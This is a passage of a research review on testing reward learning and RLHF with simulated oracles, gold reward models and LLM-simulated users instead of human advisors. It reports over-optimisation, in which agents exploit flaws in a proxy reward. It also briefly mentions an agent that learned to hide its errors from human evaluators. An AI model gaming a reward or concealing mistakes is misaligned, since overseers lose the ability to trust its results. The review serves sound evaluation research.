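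The difference mattered more when agents learned from few answers. When the researchers divided the data into groups of about 18 to 90 preferences, agents trained with the regret version came close to the best possible score more often. With about 180 preferences or more, agents trained with either version always came close. The comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward agent did worse than one that moved at random.

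Part of the problem was that comparisons of summed reward cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every move. Adding 2 points per move changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so every preference stays the same. But if the reward for each move was −1, it becomes +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. Many experiments give every episode the same length, which makes the constant harmless. Knox and colleagues suggest that the inability to detect the constant may partly explain why experiments do this.

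*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people's answers follow regret but the learner assumes they follow summed reward. The learner then fits each action's advantage relative to the best action and treats it as reward. An exact fit doesn't harm the agent's choices, because optimal moves earn 0 and all others lose points. However, an undetectable constant added to every value can still change those choices. In the task where each move loses 1 point, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2. If the constant raises every value by more than 1 point, walking back and forth forever earns more than finishing.

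Instead of changing the formula, researchers could also try to make people's preferences follow the model that the learner assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to do this. If these work, an oracle based on that model becomes a more realistic substitute for the people influenced, but not for advisors who haven't been influenced in the same way.

### How much a wrong model of people costs

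No learner will have an exact model of its advisor, so it matters how quickly the learner's results worsen as the model's error grows. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this for learners that infer a reward from demonstrations. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action the same probability as the person does, and grows as the probabilities move apart.

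Their first theorem shows that if actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. However, the person in the proof deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

The second theorem excludes such people. It requires, roughly, that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

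expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c is a positive constant that depends on how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error then halves the bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues admit that simple exceptions to the condition exist, but the simulated biases they tested followed the expected pattern. These included short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling the outcome.

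The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the learner's model of the player step by step from a nearly optimal pilot to this imitation. As they did, the learner's estimate of the pad's location improved. Some improvement was inevitable, because the final model was identical to the program that produced the behavior. But the experiment also showed that small errors in the model did not cause sudden large errors in the inferred reward.

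If an oracle draws its answers from the same formula the learner uses to model human choice, the learner's model has no error. The test then measures performance only at zero model error, a condition no human advisor will meet.

*Human irrationality* (2021) is less reassuring about larger errors in the learner's model. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's tests, using the wrong model impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. A learner that knew the type of irrationality could allow for it, and sometimes learned more than it would have from a rational person. These results are consistent with the second theorem of Hong and colleagues, because its bound rises with the model's error and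 so offers little protection when the error is large.

Adjusting the formula may not be enough. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner, 2023) summarises a paper by Lindner and Mennatallah El-Assady on how reinforcement learning models human feedback. Most methods assume fixed preferences, rational choices and a constant amount of noise. Lindner and El-Assady argue that feedback instead varies with a person's personality and knowledge, and with the context. A doctor, for example, may judge a medical assistant more carefully than someone judges an app on their phone. Feedback also adapts, because both the person and the system change as they interact.

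Their paper calls for research and reports no experiment, but some of the evidence described earlier supports it. Participants in the virtual dog experiment judged the same step differently after seeing different behaviour, and teachers of the card game Set graded the same mistakes by different rules. No single value of β can represent either pattern. Lindner acknowledges that more realistic models will probably make the learning problem harder.

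### Good scores for poor behaviour

Even if the true reward is available, an experimenter has to decide how to compare the learned reward with it. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how researchers in human–robot interaction do this. In their experiments, the reward of a robot's path is usually a weighted sum of features, such as its length and the risk of collision. The simulated user has hidden weights w, and the learner estimates them as w′.

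Parameter-based measures compare the weights directly. The most common is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

alignment = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖).

Reward-based measures compare behaviour. The robot plans the best path for w′, and the experimenter calculates how much reward that path earns under w, often as a share of the highest possible reward.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show how both can mislead, using the example of a robot that drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The user gives equal weight, (0.5, 0.5), to a short path and a smooth one. Estimate A of these weights is (0.4, 0.6), and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). The table gives the reward the user would assign to the resulting paths on two tasks with different destinations. All values are negative because both features are penalties.

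| Weights | Alignment | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have equal alignment, although A leads to the better path on the first task. A reward-based measure would therefore rank A higher after the first task, but B is perfect on the second.

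The losses here are small, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that whenever alignment is even slightly below 1, the robot can fall short of the best reward by any amount. A good relative reward on a training task also guarantees nothing on a new one. This is because the best path can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, as when a robot switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right.

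They then compared random weights on three simulated tasks: driving with limited turns, driving in traffic, and serving drinks with a robot arm. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. In some cases, an alignment of about 0.95 came with a normalised reward below 0.25, where 1 is best. Relative reward on one task predicted relative reward on another fairly well for serving drinks (a correlation of 0.80), but much less well for the two driving tasks (0.44 and 0.48).

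The estimates in these tests were random rather than learned, so the results don't show how often published evaluations have gone wrong. They do give a good reason to test a learned reward on several tasks, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend.

A reward that predicts preferences well can still lead to bad behaviour, because an agent trained on it moves into situations that the test data hardly covered. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough error on test data rules out a bad policy. But for any fixed level of error, the agent can still learn a bad policy with some realistic data sets.

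### Large models in the role of people

For tasks such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can give an oracle the true reward, so researchers use a "gold" reward model, a large language model trained to score answers as people would, and treat its scores as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed.

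Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that scored highly with a proxy, or trained a model to produce them. The gold score rose at first but later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is called over-optimisation.

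The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised answers, and α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in the choice formula). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, twice as far from the original. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula is R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

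Measuring curves this precise with human judges would have taken an enormous number of labels. The experiment measures how the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels grows as the proxy is optimized, and how larger proxies and more data reduce it. It does not measure the gap between the labels and what people want, an omission Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. An answer that exploits a flaw in the gold model therefore counts as a real improvement.

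*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies the design by likening a small model that imitates a powerful gold model to a large model that imitates the "human RM" (human reward model). This analogy works if human judgement is just a more complex scoring function, but it is weaker if people contradict themselves, tire, or judge the same answer differently in different contexts.

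Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They find that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 500 to 250,000 comparisons doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The law fits their measurements very well, explaining 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

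Both overlaps occur in their tests with noisy labels. The gold model's scores determine the labels and measure success, and the errors come from the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard assumption for training such proxies. The accompanying proof also assumes that errors are independent, so the law may be too optimistic for advisors who repeat the same mistake.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks its gold model instead of assuming it is accurate. The gold score is the average of two models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. On 444 pairs of answers, the two models agreed 91 per cent of the time, and three judges from other model families agreed with the gold score on 85 to 87 per cent. The outside judges matter because the agents and proxies in the main experiments also came from the Qwen and Llama families and might have shared the gold models' systematic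 errors. But the judges are also language models, so they and the gold models could still agree on something that people would reject.

In this study, the gold score levelled off instead of falling, and by the end of training the gold models did not support 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a penalty that kept agents close to their starting point. Gao and colleagues switched this penalty off in most of their runs. Optimising a proxy therefore does not always make the gold score fall.

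Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* how much a conclusion can depend on the gold model. They trained judges of creative writing that either reasoned before choosing the better story or answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when they used the judges to train other models to write, the judges that answered immediately led to the higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons.

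The gold model came from the same family as the judges, and it too answered immediately. Raychev and colleagues say that the two might share preferences, which would explain part of the advantage. They had a different model judge 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the writers trained by immediate judges in 42, which is too close to half to settle the question. The gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79 per cent of the votes it had not seen. It also gave high scores to repetitive writing. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best-scoring stage of training with an immediate judge began with the same line.

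### Errors that only a known truth reveals

Despite these problems, some errors can't be measured without a known truth. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when the true reward is unknown, researchers have to judge a learned reward indirectly, by training an agent on it and asking people whether they approve of the result. Researchers then use human approval for both training and evaluation, so this test is circular too. If an agent learns to hide its errors from people, as the software assistant described earlier did, the same people will probably miss them in the evaluation. The experiment's designers could detect this problem only because they knew the true value of every outcome.

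Over-optimisation also needs a second measure, because the proxy score doesn't reveal it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found another hidden error, in which an agent trained alongside a learned reward behaves well even though the finished reward fails to train a new agent from scratch. Someone who watched only the first agent would consider the reward a success.

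Knowing the true reward also reduces the computation some tests need. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that researchers can calculate without training an agent. A small distance from the true reward predicts good behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares the preferences implied by a reward function with a person's own, so it doesn't need the true reward. However, this test needs a person again, and mistakes in their answers can affect the result.

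The defence therefore covers errors that arise between the advisor's answers and the agent's behaviour, but not errors between what people want and what they answer. The delivery task covers some of the second kind, because Knox and colleagues taught participants the true reward and then let them answer in their own way. This gave the experiment a known truth for scoring without assuming that people choose by formula. The method works only for tasks whose reward people can learn in a few minutes, and it measures how well they express a goal they were given, which may be easier than expressing their own.

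Experimenters can remove the second overlap without recruiting anyone, by generating answers with one rule and giving the learner another. Knox and colleagues' main simulations did not do this. On 100 random delivery grids, each version of the choice formula generated its own training data, and the regret version did better at every amount of data. This shows which version would let a learner learn more if people followed it exactly, but not which learner copes better with people who follow neither. Training each learner on answers generated by the other's rule would show that. For the gamble with a win of 2 points, adding one oracle that errs one time in ten would be enough to expose the learner's mistake.

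## Do oracles and people rank learning algorithms in the same order?

An oracle whose rule suits the learner too well will overstate what the learner can achieve with people. A researcher who only wants to choose between algorithms could still use such an oracle if the error were about the same for all of them. Oracle results can support two claims, either of which can be true when the other is false. The first is that performance levels will be similar, so an agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts with the oracle will succeed in about 80 per cent with people. The second is that the algorithms will rank in the same order, so the one that does best with the oracle will also do best with people.

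### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure of agreement on order is Spearman's rank correlation. An experimenter ranks the n algorithms once by their results with the oracle and once by their results with people, then takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each algorithm. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite orders. If two orders of six algorithms differ only by a swap of the third and fourth, two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. If people instead put the oracle's top-ranked algorithm last and the other five each move up a place, the squared differences add up to 30 and ρ falls to 0.14.

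Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, and only six of those rankings agree with a given order at 0.94 or better, so a random ranking would do that well about once in 120 attempts. The next possible value above 0.94 is 1, and a ranking that scores 0.94 is a single swap away from it.

Swapping any two neighbours in the ranking also lowers ρ by the same amount, although only swapping the best two would make a researcher pick the wrong algorithm. It is therefore useful to report the selection loss as well, which is the best score any of the algorithms achieves with people minus the score that the algorithm ranked first with the oracle achieves with people.

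### When people take over from a robot

*Q-OIL* tests the claim about ranking order with takeovers of a simulated robot arm. The researchers first studied how people behave by having eight participants, who already knew how to steer robots remotely, each supervise the arm on three tasks. This gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. Participants watched two camera views and could take control at any time with a hand-held controller. The learner was always HIL, a method that adds the corrections to the robot's own experience and learns from both through the task's reward.

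To evaluate the takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy and value function for each task. Many simulated supervisors take over when a single action is much worse than the reference policy's choice. People instead took over after the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen in the preceding steps. The robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best one, when they took over as when they left the robot alone.

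The corrections were often poor. The researchers scored each action by

n(s, a) / n(s, a\*),

the number of steps needed to reach the goal after that action, divided by the number needed after the best action. The reference policy scores 1. Demonstrations by people averaged 1.91, and corrections during takeovers averaged 3.16. About 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot in a worse position than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

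Some of this may reflect a difference in strategy. People sometimes grasped an object from one side while the robot's final policy grasped it from the other, and both approaches succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The value function is learned, so it may underestimate the value of a grasp that the reference policy seldom uses. Participants also learned a protocol before they started, and they took over when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the protocol gave them those criteria, the finding about timing partly reflects their instructions.

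### Three simulated supervisors and one human ranking

The researchers then built the progress-based supervisor mentioned earlier, which takes over with probability α if

V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ,

and with probability β otherwise. They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best matched people's takeovers. This gave a window of nine steps and a threshold of about −0.158, so the rule reacts to a clear loss of ground more than to a mere pause.

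They compared this supervisor with two others. One used the action-error rule from *RLIF* (2023), which triggers a takeover when the robot's current action is too far below the reference. The other took over at random, as often as people did. All three took their corrections from a half-trained policy that succeeded 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and their takeovers lasted about as long as people's shorter ones. The comparison is well controlled because the supervisors differed only in when they took over.

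The human ranking came from a second study, in which four people supervised six learners on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. The learners were:

- Q-OIL, which gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during takeovers and also imitates them a little;
- Q-OIL without the imitation;
- BC+RL, which has the imitation but not the bonus;
- HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections;
- HIL;
- RLIF, which treats a takeover as a penalty for what the robot did just before it.

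The progress-based supervisor ranked the six algorithms in the same order as people did (rank correlation 1.0). The other two supervisors agreed less well. The action-error rule made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people, and random takeovers helped HIL, which failed to learn within the allotted time under human supervision.

A random order would match perfectly once in 720 attempts on average, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, even with three supervisors to choose from. The result is still weaker than a correlation of 1.0 suggests. Three of the six learners are versions of one method, since Q-OIL with its bonus set to zero is BC+RL. HIL and RLIF both failed with people, so their order relative to each other means little. Swapping them would have lowered the correlation to 0.94 without making the supervisor any worse.

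The human ranking is also uncertain, because each learner's place rests on eight runs by four people. To estimate how uncertain, one could use the 48 runs to rank the learners separately for each pair of participants, then compare the two rankings for each of the three ways of splitting the group into pairs. If the rankings agreed at only 0.8, for example, the difference between an oracle at 0.9 and one at 1.0 would mean little.

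The researchers fitted the rule to the moments at which people took over, not to the ranking, so the tuning did not guarantee that the oracle and people would rank the algorithms in the same order. But the ranking tasks came from the same set of simulated tasks as the takeover data and used the same kind of interface. It is still unknown whether nine steps is the right window for a different robot, or for people who have never steered a robot.

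The progress rule was also poor at predicting individual takeovers. On data not used for tuning, it flagged 61 per cent of the moments at which people intervened, but only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were ones at which people had intervened. The corresponding figures for the action-error rule were 45 and 11 per cent. In the terms that Zhou and colleagues use for simulated users, the progress rule has ranking agreement but little fidelity to the individual. This may be enough for comparing algorithms, as long as the takeovers happen in the right kind of situation.

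### Earlier comparisons with people

Older experiments mostly compared how well agents performed with human and oracle feedback, rather than how the algorithms ranked under each. Christiano and colleagues found that on simulated robot tasks, a person's answer was between 50 and 100 per cent as useful as the oracle's. On most of the Atari games, human answers did as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic answers.

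The exceptions went in both directions. A four-legged robot learned better from people than from the oracle, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people approved of any progress towards overtaking, which helped an agent that seldom managed to overtake by chance. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result came from a single run, while the oracle results were averages of three or five runs, so small differences are not worth interpreting.

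These results contain no ranking of algorithms, because only one algorithm learned from people. Christiano and colleagues tested several versions of it, but only with synthetic answers. They chose to ask for comparisons of clips rather than scores, mainly because people find it much easier to be consistent when comparing. In one experiment, they gave the learner exact scores from the oracle instead. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on Atari. But an oracle's scores are perfectly consistent, so the experiment did not test the main reason for asking people for comparisons.

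*AlpacaFarm* (2023) mainly tested whether simulated annotators and people rank methods for training language models to follow instructions in the same order. Its simulated annotators were 13 combinations of language models and prompts. During training, the researchers also reversed a quarter of the annotators' answers to imitate human inconsistency. They trained and judged six methods in simulation, then did both again with paid crowd workers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against an older model.

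| Method | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration, which trains on such best answers | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised training on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised training on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME, which trains on the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |

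The oracle and human rankings differ only in the order of the two supervised models, which are adjacent, so the correlation is 0.94. It rises to 0.98 when the researchers include models they did not train. A high correlation is easier to reach with that wider set, because the simulated scores then range from 11 to 79 per cent and the best and worst models are easy to tell apart.

The two supervised models don't learn from preferences, which leaves four methods whose training depended on the annotators. Those four kept their order, which a random ranking would do one time in 24. The researchers left two other methods out of the human test because they had done badly during development, so the comparison could not have shown whether people's feedback would have suited them better.

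The simulation correctly identified PPO as the best of these methods to use with human feedback, but its win rates did not match those from human judges. In simulation, PPO seemed to improve on its starting model by ten percentage points. When people judged the same PPO model, trained on simulated answers, it won 43 per cent of comparisons, against 44 per cent for the starting model.

A second simulated annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt, ranked the learning algorithms differently from people, even though it matched the majority vote of three people about as often as another person did (65 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent). With this annotator, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, whereas with people PPO did better. The annotator was also far more consistent than people, with a variability of 0.10 against their 0.35 on the researchers' scale. Feedback from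 people and from the noisy annotators led to over-optimisation, but feedback from this one did not, so the methods that push the learned reward hardest seemed safe.

The noisy annotators were more useful for choosing a method, but the consistent annotator was better for training a model to release. The PPO model trained with the consistent annotator won 50 per cent of comparisons judged by humans, seven percentage points more than the model trained with the noisy annotators.

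### Similar levels in a different order

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) contains the opposite case. About 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics compared clips of simulated robots and games, and a script compared clips by the task's true reward. The researchers trained three algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which learn from recordings instead of by acting in the environment. They paired each algorithm with two types of reward model, a simple neural network and a transformer, which can weigh different moments of a clip against each other, for a total of six combinations. Scores for the walking and running robots are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

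| Combination | Scripted answers | Crowd answers | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 | −22.9 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 | −0.4 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | −0.8 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | +8.4 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | +3.6 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 | −0.8 |

The algorithms rank very differently with scripted answers than with crowd answers, although average performance is similar, at 64 and 62 respectively. The algorithm that ranks first with scripted answers ranks fifth with crowd answers, the rank correlation is 0.37, and the selection loss is 21 points. Similar averages are therefore not enough to show that a script is a good substitute for people.

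TD3BC with the simple network causes most of this disagreement. Without it, the two rankings of the other five combinations differ by a single swap. Its fall is probably not due to chance, because it did worse with crowd answers on all nine sets of recordings for these robots. The script predicted the crowd ranking much better on the other two groups of tasks. The rank correlation was 0.89 for a robot finding its way through mazes and 0.94 for a robot hand, and the selection losses were 0.2 points and zero.

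*Uni-RLHF* suggests that a transformer fits human judgement better because it can pick out key events. People may judge a clip by its most striking moment, while a script that adds up rewards step by step gives answers that a simple network can reproduce. This would match the results for TD3BC, but IQL did slightly better with the simple network whether the answers came from people or the script, so it can't be the whole explanation.

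The scores also show that the gap between agents trained on human answers and agents trained on synthetic ones varies. In 2017, an agent trained by people failed at the game Qbert. In later work, an agent trained on crowd answers scored 11,302 on the same game, and one trained on scripted answers scored 8,171. By then, the learning method, the recordings and the preparation of the workers had changed. The workers saw five examples with explanations, and the researchers discarded answers from those who did badly on test questions. In one driving task, these steps brought the workers' agreement with the researchers' own answers to 98 per cent. People without such preparation might differ more from a script.

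By 2026, the test had changed. Christiano and colleagues tried one algorithm with people, while *AlpacaFarm* and *Uni-RLHF* tried several. *Q-OIL* builds an oracle from recordings of what people do, then compares how well it and rival oracles match the same human ranking. Researchers have also begun to check the rankings that simulated users produce for conversational agents.

### Why the order can survive when the level does not

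The last column of the table above holds the explanation. Call the change in an algorithm's score between oracle and people its shift. If every algorithm had the same shift, the order could not change, however large the shift was. Suppose algorithm A leads algorithm B by g points with the oracle. People reverse the order only if

shift of B − shift of A > g.

In *AlpacaFarm*, people scored all six methods higher than the simulated annotators did, by 1.3 to 8.3 points. The two supervised models were 2.5 points apart with simulated annotators, but the lower one gained 6.1 points more than the other when people judged them, so they changed places. In *Uni-RLHF*, TD3BC scored 11.5 points higher with the simple network than with the transformer when the answers were scripted, but switching to human answers shifted the two scores by amounts that differed by 31.4 points. A large lead with an oracle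 is therefore more likely to hold with people than a small one, and a lead of a point or two is almost no evidence of which method would do better with people.

Changing the advisor affects algorithms differently when they depend on the advisor in different ways. HG-DAgger treats each correction as the right action, which works very well if the corrections come from a perfect oracle. *Q-OIL* tested this with corrections of four quality levels, the best from policies that always succeeded. With these perfect experts, most methods did well, and methods that copy corrections were competitive. As the experts got worse, Q-OIL stayed ahead, and its lead was widest with the weakest experts.

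A perfect oracle distorts a ranking by favouring algorithms that treat every answer as correct. It also pushes many scores close to the maximum, where tiny differences determine the order. For instance, CLIC and Diffusion Policy scored almost the same until the corrections contained random errors.

The same bias can make safeguards against human error look unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues built their learner on the assumption that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even on easy questions. This assumption is wrong for an oracle that never errs, so a researcher who tuned the learner only on that oracle's answers would have no reason to keep it. Yet occasional errors were enough to hurt the performance of the preference learners in B-Pref. Settings tuned on an oracle can also be unsuitable for human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* reports that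 suitable settings differed between simulated and human feedback, even though the methods ranked in nearly the same order.

Making the oracle's answers worse does not remove every bias. *RLIF* reports that its method strongly outperformed DAgger-family methods, especially when the experts were weak. In the human test in *Q-OIL*, however, RLIF failed to learn in the available time, while HG-DAgger, a member of that family, had moderate success. The timing of takeovers may explain the difference, because RLIF penalises the action just before a takeover. If the supervisor reacts to a single bad action, the penalty falls on that action, but a person who waits until the robot has been stuck for a while may take over after a harmless one. *RLIF* links the method's performance to the choice of takeover rule, but the two papers used different tasks and amounts of training, so this explanation remains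 a conjecture.

An easy precaution is to rank the algorithms under several oracles with different faults, such as wrong answers, late answers and takeovers at different moments. A ranking that stays the same under all of them is more likely to hold with people. If the ranking depends on one fault, researchers should measure that fault in people before choosing an algorithm.

### Frustration and effort

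All these rankings are based on how well the agent performs. People who teach an agent also care about what the teaching is like, and an oracle has no experience to report. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, objects that the usual tests with simulated feedback concentrate on how fast the agent learns and ignore factors such as frustration.

Krening and Feigh (2019) tested a method that lets a person guide an agent with spoken instructions such as "move left". They compared it with policy shaping, first in simulation and then with human participants. The new method could earn the agent more reward and be less frustrating to use. Krening reports that this held for equivalent human input. Reward and frustration favoured the same algorithm, so the study does not show people ranking algorithms differently from an oracle. It does show that two algorithms can differ in how frustrating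 they are to use, and that researchers can measure this with human participants, though not with simulated advisors.

Srivastava and colleagues (2021) summarise that line of work in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. How teachers interacted with the agent strongly affected both their frustration and how intelligent they thought it was. They were more satisfied when the agent responded quickly and followed their advice. An algorithm that weighs advice against its own experience, and sometimes rightly ignores it, could therefore score well with an oracle and still annoy the people who use it.

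People's frustration may also change the reward an agent earns. An oracle keeps answering however the agent behaves, but the volunteers on Mountain Car could stop whenever they wanted. If an algorithm annoys people enough that they stop early, it gets less advice from them than it got from the oracle, and its place in the ranking by reward could fall too. Nobody can estimate this effect from simulated runs, because it depends on when people give up.

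A program can count its own takeovers, so effort seems easier to simulate, but the result depends on how effort is measured. When a person supervised a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers and BC+RL needed 36, a reduction of more than half. The share of time under human control fell by a little over a quarter, from 25.2 per cent with BC+RL to 18.1 per cent with Q-OIL. Researchers would have to ask supervisors whether they mind the interruptions or the time at the controls more.

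## Language models as simulated users and advisors

Researchers use language models to simulate the people who interact with conversational agents. A formula can be used to determine when a simulated supervisor takes over from a robot arm, but a simulated user who discusses a half-finished website with the agent building it must be able to converse. Language models now stand in for users in tests of customer-service agents, coding agents and general assistants.

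### How a test with a simulated user works

The experimenter gives the language model a goal and a persona in a prompt that the agent never sees. The model and the agent then exchange messages until the simulated user stops or reaches a limit, and a checker scores the outcome. For example, *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that watch a simulated person carry out a task and guide them through it. One task is to restrict an app's access on a phone. The checker reads the phone's settings at the end, and the attempt passes only if the right permissions are off and everything else is unchanged. When no program can judge the result, another language model usually judges it.

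Simulated users share two advantages with earlier oracles: they have full knowledge of the goal, and repeating a test with them is cheap. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use both to train an assistant that asks questions before it orders an image. They start from a very detailed description of a picture, split it into single details, hide some of them, and rewrite the rest as a short request. The simulated user has the complete description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description of the picture, and its reward is

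u = Σᵢ wᵢχᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where the sums run over the hidden details, wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if the assistant's description contains that detail and 0 if not. If the hidden details are a red car (importance 0.8) and a cat on the left (0.4), an assistant that finds out only about the car earns 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

Language models differ from earlier oracles mainly in that their prompts don't fully determine their answers. The frozen-lake oracle follows five rules, so anyone can work out its score for any tile. A language model answers in free text, and two models given the same prompt can react differently to the same work. The error rate of a language model playing a user also has to be measured, because experimenters don't choose it in advance as they do for B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which can be set to be wrong one time in ten.

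Zhou and colleagues give examples from replays of real sessions with simulated users. In one session, the person wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. In the replays, one agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, a person building an overlay for a computer game complained that it was "just like not updating". The simulated version named the faulty function calls and supplied replacement code. One model that Zhou and colleagues tested as a user simulator included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did.

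Some tests combine planned and unplanned errors. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, the software sometimes takes control of the simulated user's actions and makes it forget a step or pick the wrong ingredient. The language model is privately informed that the mistake is there to test the assistant. The timing and type of these mistakes are as controlled as in any modified oracle, but the language model determines how the simulated user reacts to the assistant's warning.

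### One assistant, several simulated users

To find out how much the choice of model matters, Zheng and colleagues kept the assistant the same and changed only the language model playing the user. Each user model went through the same 90 cooking episodes.

| Model playing the user | Finished in time | Finished at all | Words written by the user per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
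| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

The first column corresponds to 26, 21, 19 and 2 successful episodes. The differences among the first three could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the last could not. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the smaller Qwen model had trouble following the complex instructions for playing a user. It also wrote far more than the others. Part of its low score comes from the deadline, since it finished more than a quarter of the tasks when time didn't count. A reader who saw only the result with Qwen would conclude that the assistant was nearly useless.

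Even a new version of the same model may change the results. In a separate experiment, a small assistant succeeded in 33.3 per cent of attempts with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the user and 64.4 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zheng and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because other details of the evaluations also differed. The version changed because their requests for the older model reached the newer one. A laboratory that uses a company's hosted model as its simulated user may therefore be unable to repeat its own experiment a few months later, whereas a rule written for the frozen lake will still give the same answers in ten years.

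*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with real users as a reference. It tests a fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real users, 82.4 to 84.4 per cent with three leading commercial models as users, and only about 48 per cent with two small models that had no training as simulators. A developer who relied on the leading models would expect the agent to fail about one user in six, but it fails more than one in three real users.

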